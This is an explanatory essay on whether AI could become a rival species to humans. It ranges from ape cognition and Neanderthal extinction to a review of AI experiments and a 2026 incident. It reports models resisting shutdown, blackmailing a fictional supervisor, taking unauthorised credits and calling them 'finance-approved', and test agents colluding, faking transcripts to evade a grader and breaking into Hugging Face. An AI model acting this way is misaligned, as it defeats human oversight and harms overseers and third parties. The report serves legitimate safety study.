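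In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same 16 kinds of task to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old German children to find out what is distinctive about human intelligence. The children could talk but were years away from school. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes, such as keeping track of a hidden reward. The social tasks involved communicating, learning from others and working out what someone was trying to do. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should have done better than the apes on both kinds of task.

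| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 105 | 106 | 32 |
| Physical tasks, correct | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| of which: using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Social tasks, correct | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| of which: copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children were no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks overall, but about twice as good on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning from one another, which children then use to acquire other skills. They acknowledge that humans may instead have a special ability to understand causes they cannot see, including other people's thoughts, since the children did better on three of the four tasks about causes.

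In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) object that the apes and children in this study and others like it differed in more than species. The apes were tested behind a barrier in a cage, had grown up in institutions and were mostly much older than the children. The children had seen people point at things all their lives. In an earlier experiment, children were better on average than apes at following a pointing finger to find a hidden object, but the two apes raised among humans did about as well as the children. Two apes is a small sample, but the objection is serious.

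Wobber et al. (2014) studied how these abilities develop with age and again found that children and apes differed more in the social domain than in the physical one. This partly addresses the complaint about age, but the study doesn't separate the effects of species from those of upbringing.

Even if Herrmann and colleagues are right, a modified version of the premise still holds, because learning from others is also a cognitive ability. Humans' advantage would then come more from skill at using other people's discoveries than from skill at solving problems alone.

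### Accumulated culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks the products of this kind of learning explain most of human success. *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) describes 27 American frontiersmen who set out in 1854 to cross the isthmus of Darien in Panama, ignoring the advice of the local Cuna people. Their fishhook broke, and they could not make a working replacement. They poisoned themselves with plants and a toad. Six died before a British party with Cuna guides found the rest. The Cuna, who had the same kind of brain as the frontiersmen, lived well in that forest, and so did monkeys with much smaller brains.

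In *Culture*, Boyd describes a similar case in the Arctic. All 129 men of Sir John Franklin's 1845 expedition died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, in a region where Inuit had raised children for at least 700 years.

Henrich explains this by cumulative culture. Each generation learns what the previous one knew, improves some of it and passes on more than any individual could have invented. People don't have to understand why a practice works. Cooks in parts of the Americas add wood ash to maize, which releases a vitamin that prevents the disease pellagra. When researchers asked why they did this, the cooks said it was just their custom.

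Individual intelligence still matters. *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) describes a computer-based experiment in which human reasoning mattered a great deal for innovation, but groups made more complex virtual objects than any isolated person could in the same time. Groups did best when information was easy to obtain and the population was large but only partly connected.

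AI systems may have a similar advantage. Language models start with a large share of what humans have written down, and engineers can copy them exactly. A model with 405 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes. Sending it over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 11 minutes, while a human expert needs decades of upbringing and training. If one copy works out how to repair a machine, the software running it can save the method as a note for all the others to read.

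Copying is only part of what makes a culture inventive. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* identifies three influences on innovation: how large and connected a society is, how accurately people pass things on, and how much their ideas and practices vary. Variation has the most potential to increase innovation. A million copies of one AI model would do very well on the first two but could do badly on variation, since they would tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. A copy also doesn't learn permanently from its work unless someone retrains it.

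Henrich's explanation is only partly reassuring. If knowledge and organisation matter more than individual brilliance, one brilliant machine might do as badly as the frontiersmen did in Darien. But a large population of machines that were individually no cleverer than people could still become dangerously powerful by pooling what they learned.

### The Neanderthals

Neanderthals seem a better comparison than gorillas because they were nearly as capable as we are. In a quotation collected by AI Impacts, Nick Bostrom asks why the Neanderthals did not flick "the off switch to humanity". He answers that humans anticipate threats and plan around them. This assumes that our ancestors outwitted the Neanderthals, and the evidence for that is weak.

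The Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago. Tom Higham and colleagues estimated in 2014 that they overlapped with modern humans in Europe for 2,600 to 5,400 years. Their brains were about as large as ours. Paola Villa and Wil Roebroeks reviewed the archaeological evidence that same year and found no good support for the claim that Neanderthals were inferior in hunting, tools or use of symbols.

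Neanderthals may have died out largely because there were so few of them. In a 2019 study, Krist Vaesen and colleagues simulated Neanderthal populations of 50 to 5,000 for 10,000 years. Inbreeding alone wiped out only the smallest population. When the researchers added the difficulty of finding mates and random swings in births, deaths and sex ratio, populations of every size could die out, even with no modern humans in the model.

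A model can show that a cause would have been enough, but not that it was the actual cause. Axel Timmermann reached a different result in 2020 with a simulation that included climate, competition and interbreeding. In it, sudden climate changes had little effect, and the Neanderthals disappeared at a realistic time only if modern humans were much better at exploiting scarce food. That advantage could have come from intelligence, but also from better clothing, larger social networks or more children.

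Some Neanderthals also had children with modern humans, which is why people whose ancestors lived outside Africa typically have about 2% Neanderthal DNA. This interbreeding has no obvious equivalent for humans and machines. The safest conclusion is that a population can vanish after a similar but more numerous one arrives, even if neither is clearly more intelligent.

### Competitive exclusion

Competition alone can eliminate a species. In the 1930s, the Russian biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of the single-celled organism *Paramecium* in tubes and fed them bacteria. *P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum* each flourished alone. When he put them together, *P. aurelia* survived and *P. caudatum* died out, although neither attacked the other. Biologists call the general rule competitive exclusion, which means that two species that depend on the same limited resource in the same way can't coexist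 indefinitely.

When Gause put *P. caudatum* with another species, *P. bursaria*, both survived, though in smaller numbers than each reached alone. *P. caudatum* fed mainly on bacteria in the upper part of the tube and *P. bursaria* on yeast at the bottom. *P. bursaria* could live there, where oxygen was scarce, because it carries algae that produce oxygen.

Gause compared his results with an equation for the growth of competing populations:

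dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (K₁ − N₁ − αN₂) / K₁

- N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and dN₁/dt is how fast the first is growing.
- r₁ is how fast the first would grow with plenty of room.
- K₁ is the largest population of the first that the environment can support on its own.
- α is how much room one member of the second takes from the first. If α is 0.5, two newcomers displace one resident.

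The second species has a matching equation. Suppose the environment could support 100 of either species. If α is 0.5 in both directions, they settle at about 67 each. Now suppose each member of the first species takes up 1.2 of the second's places instead of 0.5. When there are 100 of the first, they take up 120 places where only 100 exist, and the second species dies out.

Intelligence is not a term in the equation, so it could help a species only by changing the other quantities, for instance by allowing it to find more food. The important quantity for humans and AI systems is how far their needs overlap. Machines don't eat, but they need electricity, land, metals and often water for cooling. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres, including those that do no AI work, used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024.

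At present, this is mostly competition among people, because companies build data centres to sell what they produce. AI systems would be competitors themselves only if they gathered resources for their own purposes. They also depend on people, as Butler noted of the machines of his day, so they couldn't displace us and keep running until they could build chips and maintain power stations themselves.

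A small overlap between AI systems' needs and ours would not guarantee our safety. If each system took up only a hundredth of the room a person needs, 10,000 of them would still displace 100 people. *P. bursaria* left *P. caudatum* alone at the top of the tube because it could not use everything there, but a technology that people keep adapting to new uses may not be limited in this way.

### Truces between rivals

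Rivals often do better by tolerating each other than by fighting. In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves walk among herds of gelada monkeys and leave the young alone, although they could easily catch them. Vivek Venkataraman and colleagues reported in 2015 that the wolves caught rodents in 67% of their attempts when they were among the monkeys, but in only 25% elsewhere. The wolves would presumably lose this advantage if they attacked young geladas.

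Soldiers have reached similar arrangements. In parts of the Western Front during the First World War, opposing units shelled at predictable times or aimed to miss. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod argued that these truces arose because the same units faced each other for months and either side could retaliate.

In 1995 James Fearon, another political scientist, gave a general reason to expect such bargains. Suppose two sides dispute something worth 100. The stronger side has a 70% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 in the fighting, whoever wins. On average, the stronger side would gain 60 from a war and the weaker side 20. Any division that gives the stronger side between 60 and 80 is therefore better for both than war.

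If power is very unequal, a bargain still exists but is worth little to the weaker side. If the stronger side has a 99% chance of winning a prize worth 100 and would lose only 1 by fighting, it expects 98 from a fight, so the weaker side can hope to keep at most 2. Fearon also showed that bargains can fail when power is shifting, because a side that will be much stronger next year can't credibly promise to honour this year's terms. This problem would be acute if AI systems were improving quickly.

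In 1835, about 900 Māori from New Zealand arrived on the Chatham Islands with guns. The Moriori, who lived there, had renounced killing centuries earlier, and they held a council and decided to keep the peace. The Māori killed many of them and enslaved the survivors. Both peoples descended from the same Polynesian settlers, and there is no reason to think that either was more intelligent, but they differed in weapons and in their willingness to use them.

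Trade could protect humans even from a far more powerful AI. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, argued in a 2023 essay that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't talk to them. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning pipes, if we could tell them what we wanted. AI systems can talk to us. But trade would protect us only while we had something worth buying. People had nothing against horses and mules, but the number on American farms fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960, after tractors and lorries became cheaper.

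### Where a wish to dominate would come from

Exclusion and a failed truce can both happen without hostility, but only if at least one side wants something. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people wrongly assume that intelligence brings ambition. Humans seek power, they wrote, because natural selection favoured ancestors who survived and rose within their groups. AI did not evolve this way and has no survival instinct unless someone builds one in. LeCun has elsewhere cited orangutans, which are very clever but live mostly alone and show little interest in ruling others.

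Russell replied in an online discussion that an instinct is unnecessary. In this version of his coffee example, the robot's best plan includes disabling the person who might switch it off, even though it neither hates anyone nor wants power. LeCun answered that the robot would have no reason to resist once it had delivered the coffee. He also thought that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards or a way to add more when it misbehaved.

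The two agree about what would follow from the goal alone, but disagree about whether engineers would notice in time what was missing from it. The history of evolution has little bearing on that question. LeCun and Zador are probably right about where the human appetite for status comes from, but the coffee robot example does not depend on the robot having that appetite.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolution could also act on AI systems. Natural selection requires only that things vary, that copies resemble their originals and that some variants leave more copies than others. AI systems could meet all three conditions. Suppose one version of an AI system asks permission before risky steps and another doesn't. If the two start out equally common and each round of purchases by firms raises the ratio of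 the second to the first by 10%, the second will be about 117 times as common after 50 rounds (1.1^50), even though nobody chose that result. Hendrycks expects competition among companies and armies to produce a similar process that favours systems that deceive people and gain power.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich responded in *The Selfish Machine?* that this process is more like domestication. Breeders chose obedient dogs to have puppies, and developers can likewise discard a model that lies to them. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems which "went feral", copying themselves without human supervision, could become dangerous in the way Hendrycks describes. But breeders can select only for what they notice, so developers who reject models they catch lying may end up with honest models or with ones that lie more skilfully.

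*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, August 2026) develops LeCun and Zador's side of the argument. Living things die unless they constantly take in food and repair themselves, so evolution gave them drives to do so. A language model has no such need. Its data centre uses electricity, but staff maintain the supply, which plays no part in the model's decisions. People select AI for usefulness, which should make it submissive. Heylighen therefore worries less about rebellion than about flattery, since chatbots that agree with everything have encouraged some users' delusions.

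This is a good reason not to expect an AI system to fear death as an animal does. It is less convincing as a reply to the coffee robot example, because completing tasks is a large part of being useful. Heylighen imagines an AI that tries to save its user's job by finding material to blackmail the user's boss. He expects training to prevent this, but his example implies that a system without drives of its own could still choose harmful means.

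He also argues that no machine could pursue a single goal at all costs, because there are too many possibilities to check. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^2000 possible 500-word answers. Language models avoid this search by going straight to plausible continuations. What counts as plausible reflects the values of the people who wrote the training texts, so in his view a model would never generate a plan to turn humans into paperclips.

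Human writing also contains many accounts of conquest and fraud, so learning from it does not guarantee decent plans. A system can also pursue one goal very effectively without checking every possibility. By Heylighen's own rough estimate, chess allows about 10^88 sequences of moves, and a chess program can win by examining only a tiny fraction of them.

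## Experiments on whether AI models have goals and protect them

Arguments about evolution and training can suggest how likely an AI system is to have goals. Researchers can also test for goals by putting a system in a situation where a goal would change its behavior. They have studied how hard language models work at a task, whether models have consistent preferences, whether they resist shutdown or replacement, and whether their mistakes all tend toward the same outcome.

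### How hard models try

A system can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these two causes. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of three to five blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of the blocks. It started without their heights but could measure them any number of times, with a random error of about 10% each time.

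For comparison, the researchers also gave each model the parts of the task separately, such as estimating the height of a single block. From these results they calculated how well the model would do at the whole task if it used all the ability it had shown:

Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (full-ability result − random result)

Suppose two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and a model using its full ability would average 17 cm. If its towers actually average 16.5 cm, it scores 1.5/2, or 0.75.

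Most models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Nine measurements per block would have cut the typical error to a third of what one measurement gives. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full effort. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell short of full effort.

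The models came out in roughly the same order on different tasks, so the score probably measures something about the model. But these models are from early 2025 or before, and the researchers left out reasoning models because those models often invented the simulated world's replies. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt, and a model that measures each block once may be following a habit from training, such as finishing quickly. Given this result, the single-minded machine in the coffee example describes the tested models poorly, but companies have good reason to train later ones to try harder.

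### Whether models have preferences of their own

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences that nobody had put in the prompt. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders, then looked for a set of values that would explain the answers:

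P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

- P(x over y) is the probability that the model picks event x over event y.
- μ is the average value that the model puts on an event.
- σ² is how much that value varies from one answer to the next.
- Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

If x has an average value of 2 and y an average value of 1, both with a variance of 1, the model should pick x about 76% of the time.

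This worked better for more capable models. Their answers also contained fewer cycles, such as preferring a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a holiday, and a holiday to a parrot. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three, but the largest models did so in under 1%. In more than 60% of their answers to open-ended questions, the largest models named the option they were estimated to value most.

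Some of the estimated values were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more averse to future changes in their preferences, but they also tended to be more opposed to gaining power by force. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have already emerged in AI.

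There is good evidence that models answer consistently, but weaker evidence that their answers reflect values. The researchers swapped the order of the options, so a model that always answers "A" would pick each event half the time. Their method would record it as indifferent, although its answers depended entirely on the layout. Larger models were less prone to such inconsistency. Still, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that the cultural values models express vary greatly depending on how the questions are presented. GPT-4o may also deny valuing one country's people over another's if asked directly, and it isn't obvious why the forced choices should count as its real opinion and the denial should not.

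As models from different companies became more capable, their preferences also became more alike. The researchers suspect this is because the models' training texts overlap. If so, the preferences may be a summary of what people have written, though they could still affect what a model does. But picking a sentence has no consequences for a model, and the researchers say their results don't indicate that current models actively resist changes to their values.

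### Palisade's shutdown tests

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models would act to avoid a shutdown. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one (Thorstad 2026, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*). Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would start a script that shut the model down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

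Palisade then added instructions to the user's message. Asking the model to comply with shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the message said to comply even if the task was unfinished. It fell to 2% when the message said that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

*The Law of Stop* (2026), an article on the governance of AI agents, reports that some models resisted shutdown at rates of up to 97% even when explicitly instructed to allow it. Palisade found more resistance when the instruction was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, according to a small replication published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety.

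Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that the models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not clearly told which took priority. Their team told three models that shutdown had priority and that the way to comply was to run the command again. Resistance fell to zero, and stayed there when the message added that a newer system would replace the model, which is when a survival instinct should have been strongest. The models also complied every time if the shutdown came after they had handed in their answers.

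The BlueDot project tested OpenAI's o4-mini 100 times with each set of instructions. The model resisted in about 15% of runs with Palisade's wording and in none with DeepMind's. The true rate with DeepMind's wording could still be as high as about 3%, but the drop is much too large to be chance.

Thorstad adds that Palisade used a single task in which nothing terrible could happen, and that most of the resistance to clear instructions came from one model. He is right that this is far from showing that people couldn't stop a system about to cause a catastrophe. The DeepMind results are also strong evidence against a survival instinct. They are weaker evidence against behavior like that of Russell's coffee robot, which avoids shutdown only to finish its task. The models behaved much like that under Palisade's original instructions. But unlike Russell's robot, which cares only about the coffee,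 most of them allowed the shutdown once it was clear what the user wanted.

### Shutdown requests to newer models

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models on more ordinary work. The researchers took records of AI systems doing programming tasks, cut each record off partway, inserted a shutdown request and had the model respond. An agent has some reason to distrust such a request, because outsiders can plant false instructions in the files it reads. The researchers therefore let the model check a digital signature showing that the request came from its authorised operator. They ran 63,000 trials across the seven models, using 150 tasks or sessions, six kinds of request and ten interruption points.

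The models failed to stop in 0.8%, 1.4% or 3.6% of trials, depending on the set of tasks. The highest figure came from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The researchers had also tested the models there without the signature check, and had planted 32 false requests in the files and data each model read:

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | False requests obeyed, of 32 |
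|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Unless a test also checks how a model responds to false requests to stop, a failure to stop may simply be good security. Fable 5, an Anthropic model, ignored 23% of genuine requests but obeyed only one false request, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for almost anyone who asked. A test that counts only refusals would rate Gemini as much safer than Fable, although anyone who could plant a sentence in a file could have switched Gemini off.

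Suspicion can't explain every failure. In sessions recorded from real developers, 61% of the failures came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. When the models gave a reason, it was usually unfinished work. Kimi postponed a verified shutdown because its repair was complete but not yet submitted. When Kimi received another message telling it to stop because its token budget was almost gone, it treated the order as a deadline and wrote that it had to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

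These low rates are encouraging, but they don't show that Grok has improved since Palisade's test, because Palisade measured interference with a shutdown script, while Biyani and colleagues measured whether a model stopped working when asked. They point out that an agent would also get a perfect score on their test if it persuaded its operator never to ask it to stop.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

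In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested how models react to the threat of replacement. In the best-known experiment, Claude Opus 4 had access to a fictional company's emails. The emails showed that a supervisor was going to shut Claude down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

Anthropic tested 16 models, according to Willison's blog post about the study, *Agentic Misalignment*. *The Law of Stop* gives blackmail rates of 79% to 96% for the leading models, while VentureBeat gives 65% to 96%, perhaps because it counts more models as leading. In a deliberately extreme version of the test, most models were willing to cancel an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life. As a control, Anthropic removed both the planned replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's,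 and the models then hardly ever used blackmail.

One objection is that the scenario is contrived. An inbox with one guilty secret and one deadline resembles the start of a thriller, and a model trained on thousands of thrillers may simply continue the plot. That would explain the high rates of blackmail without any wish to survive. The behaviour could still do harm, because an agent with a real email account would send a real threat even if it was only continuing a story. But 96% is not an estimate of how often models would blackmail people at work, where such a secret and deadline rarely occur together.

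Newer results are mixed. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a rerun of the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario. The models clearly refused to leak files to a competitor. In the blackmail scenario, they refused or gave hedged answers, many of which were cut off by the length limit. Either models have improved, or Anthropic's scenario has become so well known that they handle it as a special case. The paper calls for harder and less public scenarios.

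*The Law of Stop*, a 2026 paper by Yida Lu and colleagues, reports that models in its benchmark of 1,000 scenarios chose unethical ways to save themselves. In a related case study, financial agents facing dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the real data and then denied it.

Some models have also acted to protect other models. Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study of this "peer preservation". The researchers suggest that the models may be copying how people protect those they care about, but also mention "something resembling AI solidarity". Copying is the simpler explanation, since human writing is full of people who protect their friends. If it is right, a system could also learn from human writing to protect itself, without the evolutionary history that LeCun and Zador say gave humans that habit.

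### Shortcuts at work

Researchers don't need threats or secrets to test whether models break rules because it helps with a task. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven mundane office and computing jobs. In one, a company's cloud budget was about to run out. The rules allowed the model to scale down services or request an extension, but it could also take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

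The researchers ran each job in eight versions that changed one thing at a time. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. These five versions are the most informative:

| Version | Runs with shortcut, of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route works | 4 |
| Same, but success is critical | 4 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
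| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |

The last two rows are the best evidence in any of these experiments that models choose a method because it works. The models had the same permission in both, but they almost stopped taking the shortcut when it no longer helped. The rows also show that about a fifth of the 86 cases broke no rule, so 5.1% isn't the rate of disobedience.

Blocking the official route had the largest effect, while calling the task critical had none. Consistent with this, the model tried the official route first in 74 of the 83 cases that a later review confirmed. When they couldn't fix the budget by official means, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits and wrote that finance would sort it out later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. Some models also gave false accounts of what they had done. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, called an unauthorised transfer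 "finance-approved".

Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Since all ten models could do the work, this suggests that such behaviour depends on how a company trains its model, not just on the model's ability. The researchers found no sign of a coherent plan against the user.

### Wrong goals or incoherence

A model that breaks a rule in one run and keeps it in the next is hard to describe as pursuing a fixed goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this observation into a measurement. They gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

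Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. An archer has high bias if the arrows all land in the same spot to the left of the target, and high variance if they land all around it. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

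The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because hard questions take longer, but the pattern also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions and slightly less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy.

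Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If they are right, that would weaken the second-species argument, which depends on AI being a rival that keeps working towards the same end.

However, incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as variance falls. Suppose a small model has a total error of 0.40, half of it from bias, and a large model has a total error of 0.10, a fifth of it from bias. The large model is more incoherent (80% against 50%), but it is also more predictable, because its variance is 0.08 rather than 0.20.

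The measure can also make purposeful behaviour look random. If a model sabotages its shutdown in 20% of runs, and we score sabotage as 1 and compliance as 0, the bias is 0.2, so the squared bias is 0.04 and the variance is 0.16. Variance is 80% of the total, so the failure would count as 80% incoherent, although the model might carry out each act of sabotage with perfect competence. For any failure that either happens or doesn't, incoherence calculated this way is one minus the failure rate. Rare failures therefore always look incoherent, even though an agent that seriously tried to take control in one run out of a hundred would still be a major problem.

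Nearly all the tasks also had a known right answer, which the researchers needed to measure bias. They believe that training had rewarded roughly the right things for these tasks, and they accept that bias could dominate where training had rewarded the wrong things. For example, a company that rewarded a sales agent for revenue but forgot to penalise fraud might get an agent that became steadily better at fraud. Harnesses can also reduce variance, for instance by checking results and trying again. In one experiment, averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but did not change the bias.

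### A given task or a lasting aim

In every shutdown test described here, someone had given the model its task. Biyani and colleagues say their results therefore provide little evidence about goals a model might have acquired in training, which could produce more resistance to shutdown.

If a model's goals come from its instructions, people can also write limits into those instructions. Such a system would be dangerous if people used it carelessly, but it would have no goals of its own. One can argue in response that instrumental convergence doesn't require a lasting goal, because each new copy of a model could adopt the same unwanted methods while doing a different task. Nobody could list all those methods in advance to forbid them.

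The office experiment gives some support to both sides. When the researchers repeated the blocked-route version with the Gemini models on three of the tasks, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, but in most of those 4 runs an available tool could solve the problem immediately.

To show that a model had a lasting aim, researchers would need to see it work towards the same unrequested result in many unrelated tasks, however they were worded, and do its assigned tasks less well as a result. None of these experiments found that. The preferences in *Utility Engineering* were unrequested and covered many subjects, but the models only had to choose between sentences. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a test in which a very small model chose between KEEP and STOP in invented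 shutdown scenarios. The paper rightly warns that choosing KEEP does not show a motive to survive.

The failure to find a lasting aim is also hard to interpret, partly because models sometimes notice that they are in a test. As a next step, Biyani and colleagues propose training a model to have such an aim, then checking whether a shutdown test detects it. If a model trained to protect a hidden goal still stopped whenever someone asked, a low score on the test would be much less reassuring.

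## How AI agents behave in real use, and the incidents of 2026

Most AI agents do routine work, such as fixing software, and never face a blackmail plot or a planned replacement. The companies that sell them keep records of this work. These records are a better guide to normal behaviour than break-ins, which become news because something went wrong.

### Ordinary use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used data from thousands of customers who had built agents on Anthropic's models and from Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent. Researchers could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but they could see the customers' agents' actions only in isolation.

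Most Claude Code runs were short. Anthropic found that even among the longest, the agent worked for less than 25 minutes before stopping, though this rose to more than 45 minutes three months later. The rise was smooth even when new models came out, so people were probably also giving the agent more freedom. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate doubled on the hardest tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it, and the average number of times a person stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a company that sells productivity data to software teams, also found that the average session was very short, but that the top 0.1% of agents ran for over an hour.

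Experienced users let Claude Code act without approval more often than beginners did, but they also interrupted it more often. They had switched from checking every step to watching for problems, which saves time but works only if the user notices them.

None of these figures measures how often an agent did something its user hadn't authorised. In an uninterrupted session, the agent may have kept to its task, or it may have strayed without anyone noticing.

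### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The two detailed accounts, both from August, are a technical report by OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). These three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research (both AI safety groups), spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote down beforehand.

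The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can attack a program through a known weakness. The agent has to retrieve a piece of secret data, the "flag", to prove it got in. Under the instructions, only attacks through the specified weakness counted. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work to see what the models could do at their best. It had also tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

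The trouble had started in training two months earlier. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open. It tried and failed to reach the internet through a server that supplied software to the agents. Four days later, another agent left a note on the same server asking for a file it needed. Other agents soon found notes like this and added their own. By 26 May, some had used the server to reach the internet without permission, and one of OpenAI's teams had noticed.

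On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test need not stop. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the server. OpenAI replaced it, fixed the weakness the agents had used to take control of it and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, which seems fair.

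On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a way to leave messages on the new server and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One of them wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" By 13 July, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

Many of these agents had tasks that were in fact impossible, because the specified weakness gave no access to the flag. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 were 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the ones agents discussed on the board.

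Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted these flags if the agents had submitted them. But the agents had read the research paper about ExploitGym, and their written reasoning assumed that a grader would also examine their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. OpenAI was not running that check, but most of what the agents did next, including the attack, was an attempt to get past it.

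One agent with a large computing budget became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, while others looked for ways to falsify their transcripts or learn how the scoring worked. At least 96 transcripts contain faked entries, though all those the investigators found were small trials.

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online. The next day, agents got into the company's servers, and hundreds dropped other projects to join them. About 700 took part. They copied private data and four private code repositories, and gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems.

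OpenAI did not stop the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running simultaneously, and the investigators could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents only on 20 July, after agents had also taken over parts of OpenAI's research systems and set off another alarm. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model.

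### What the agents were after

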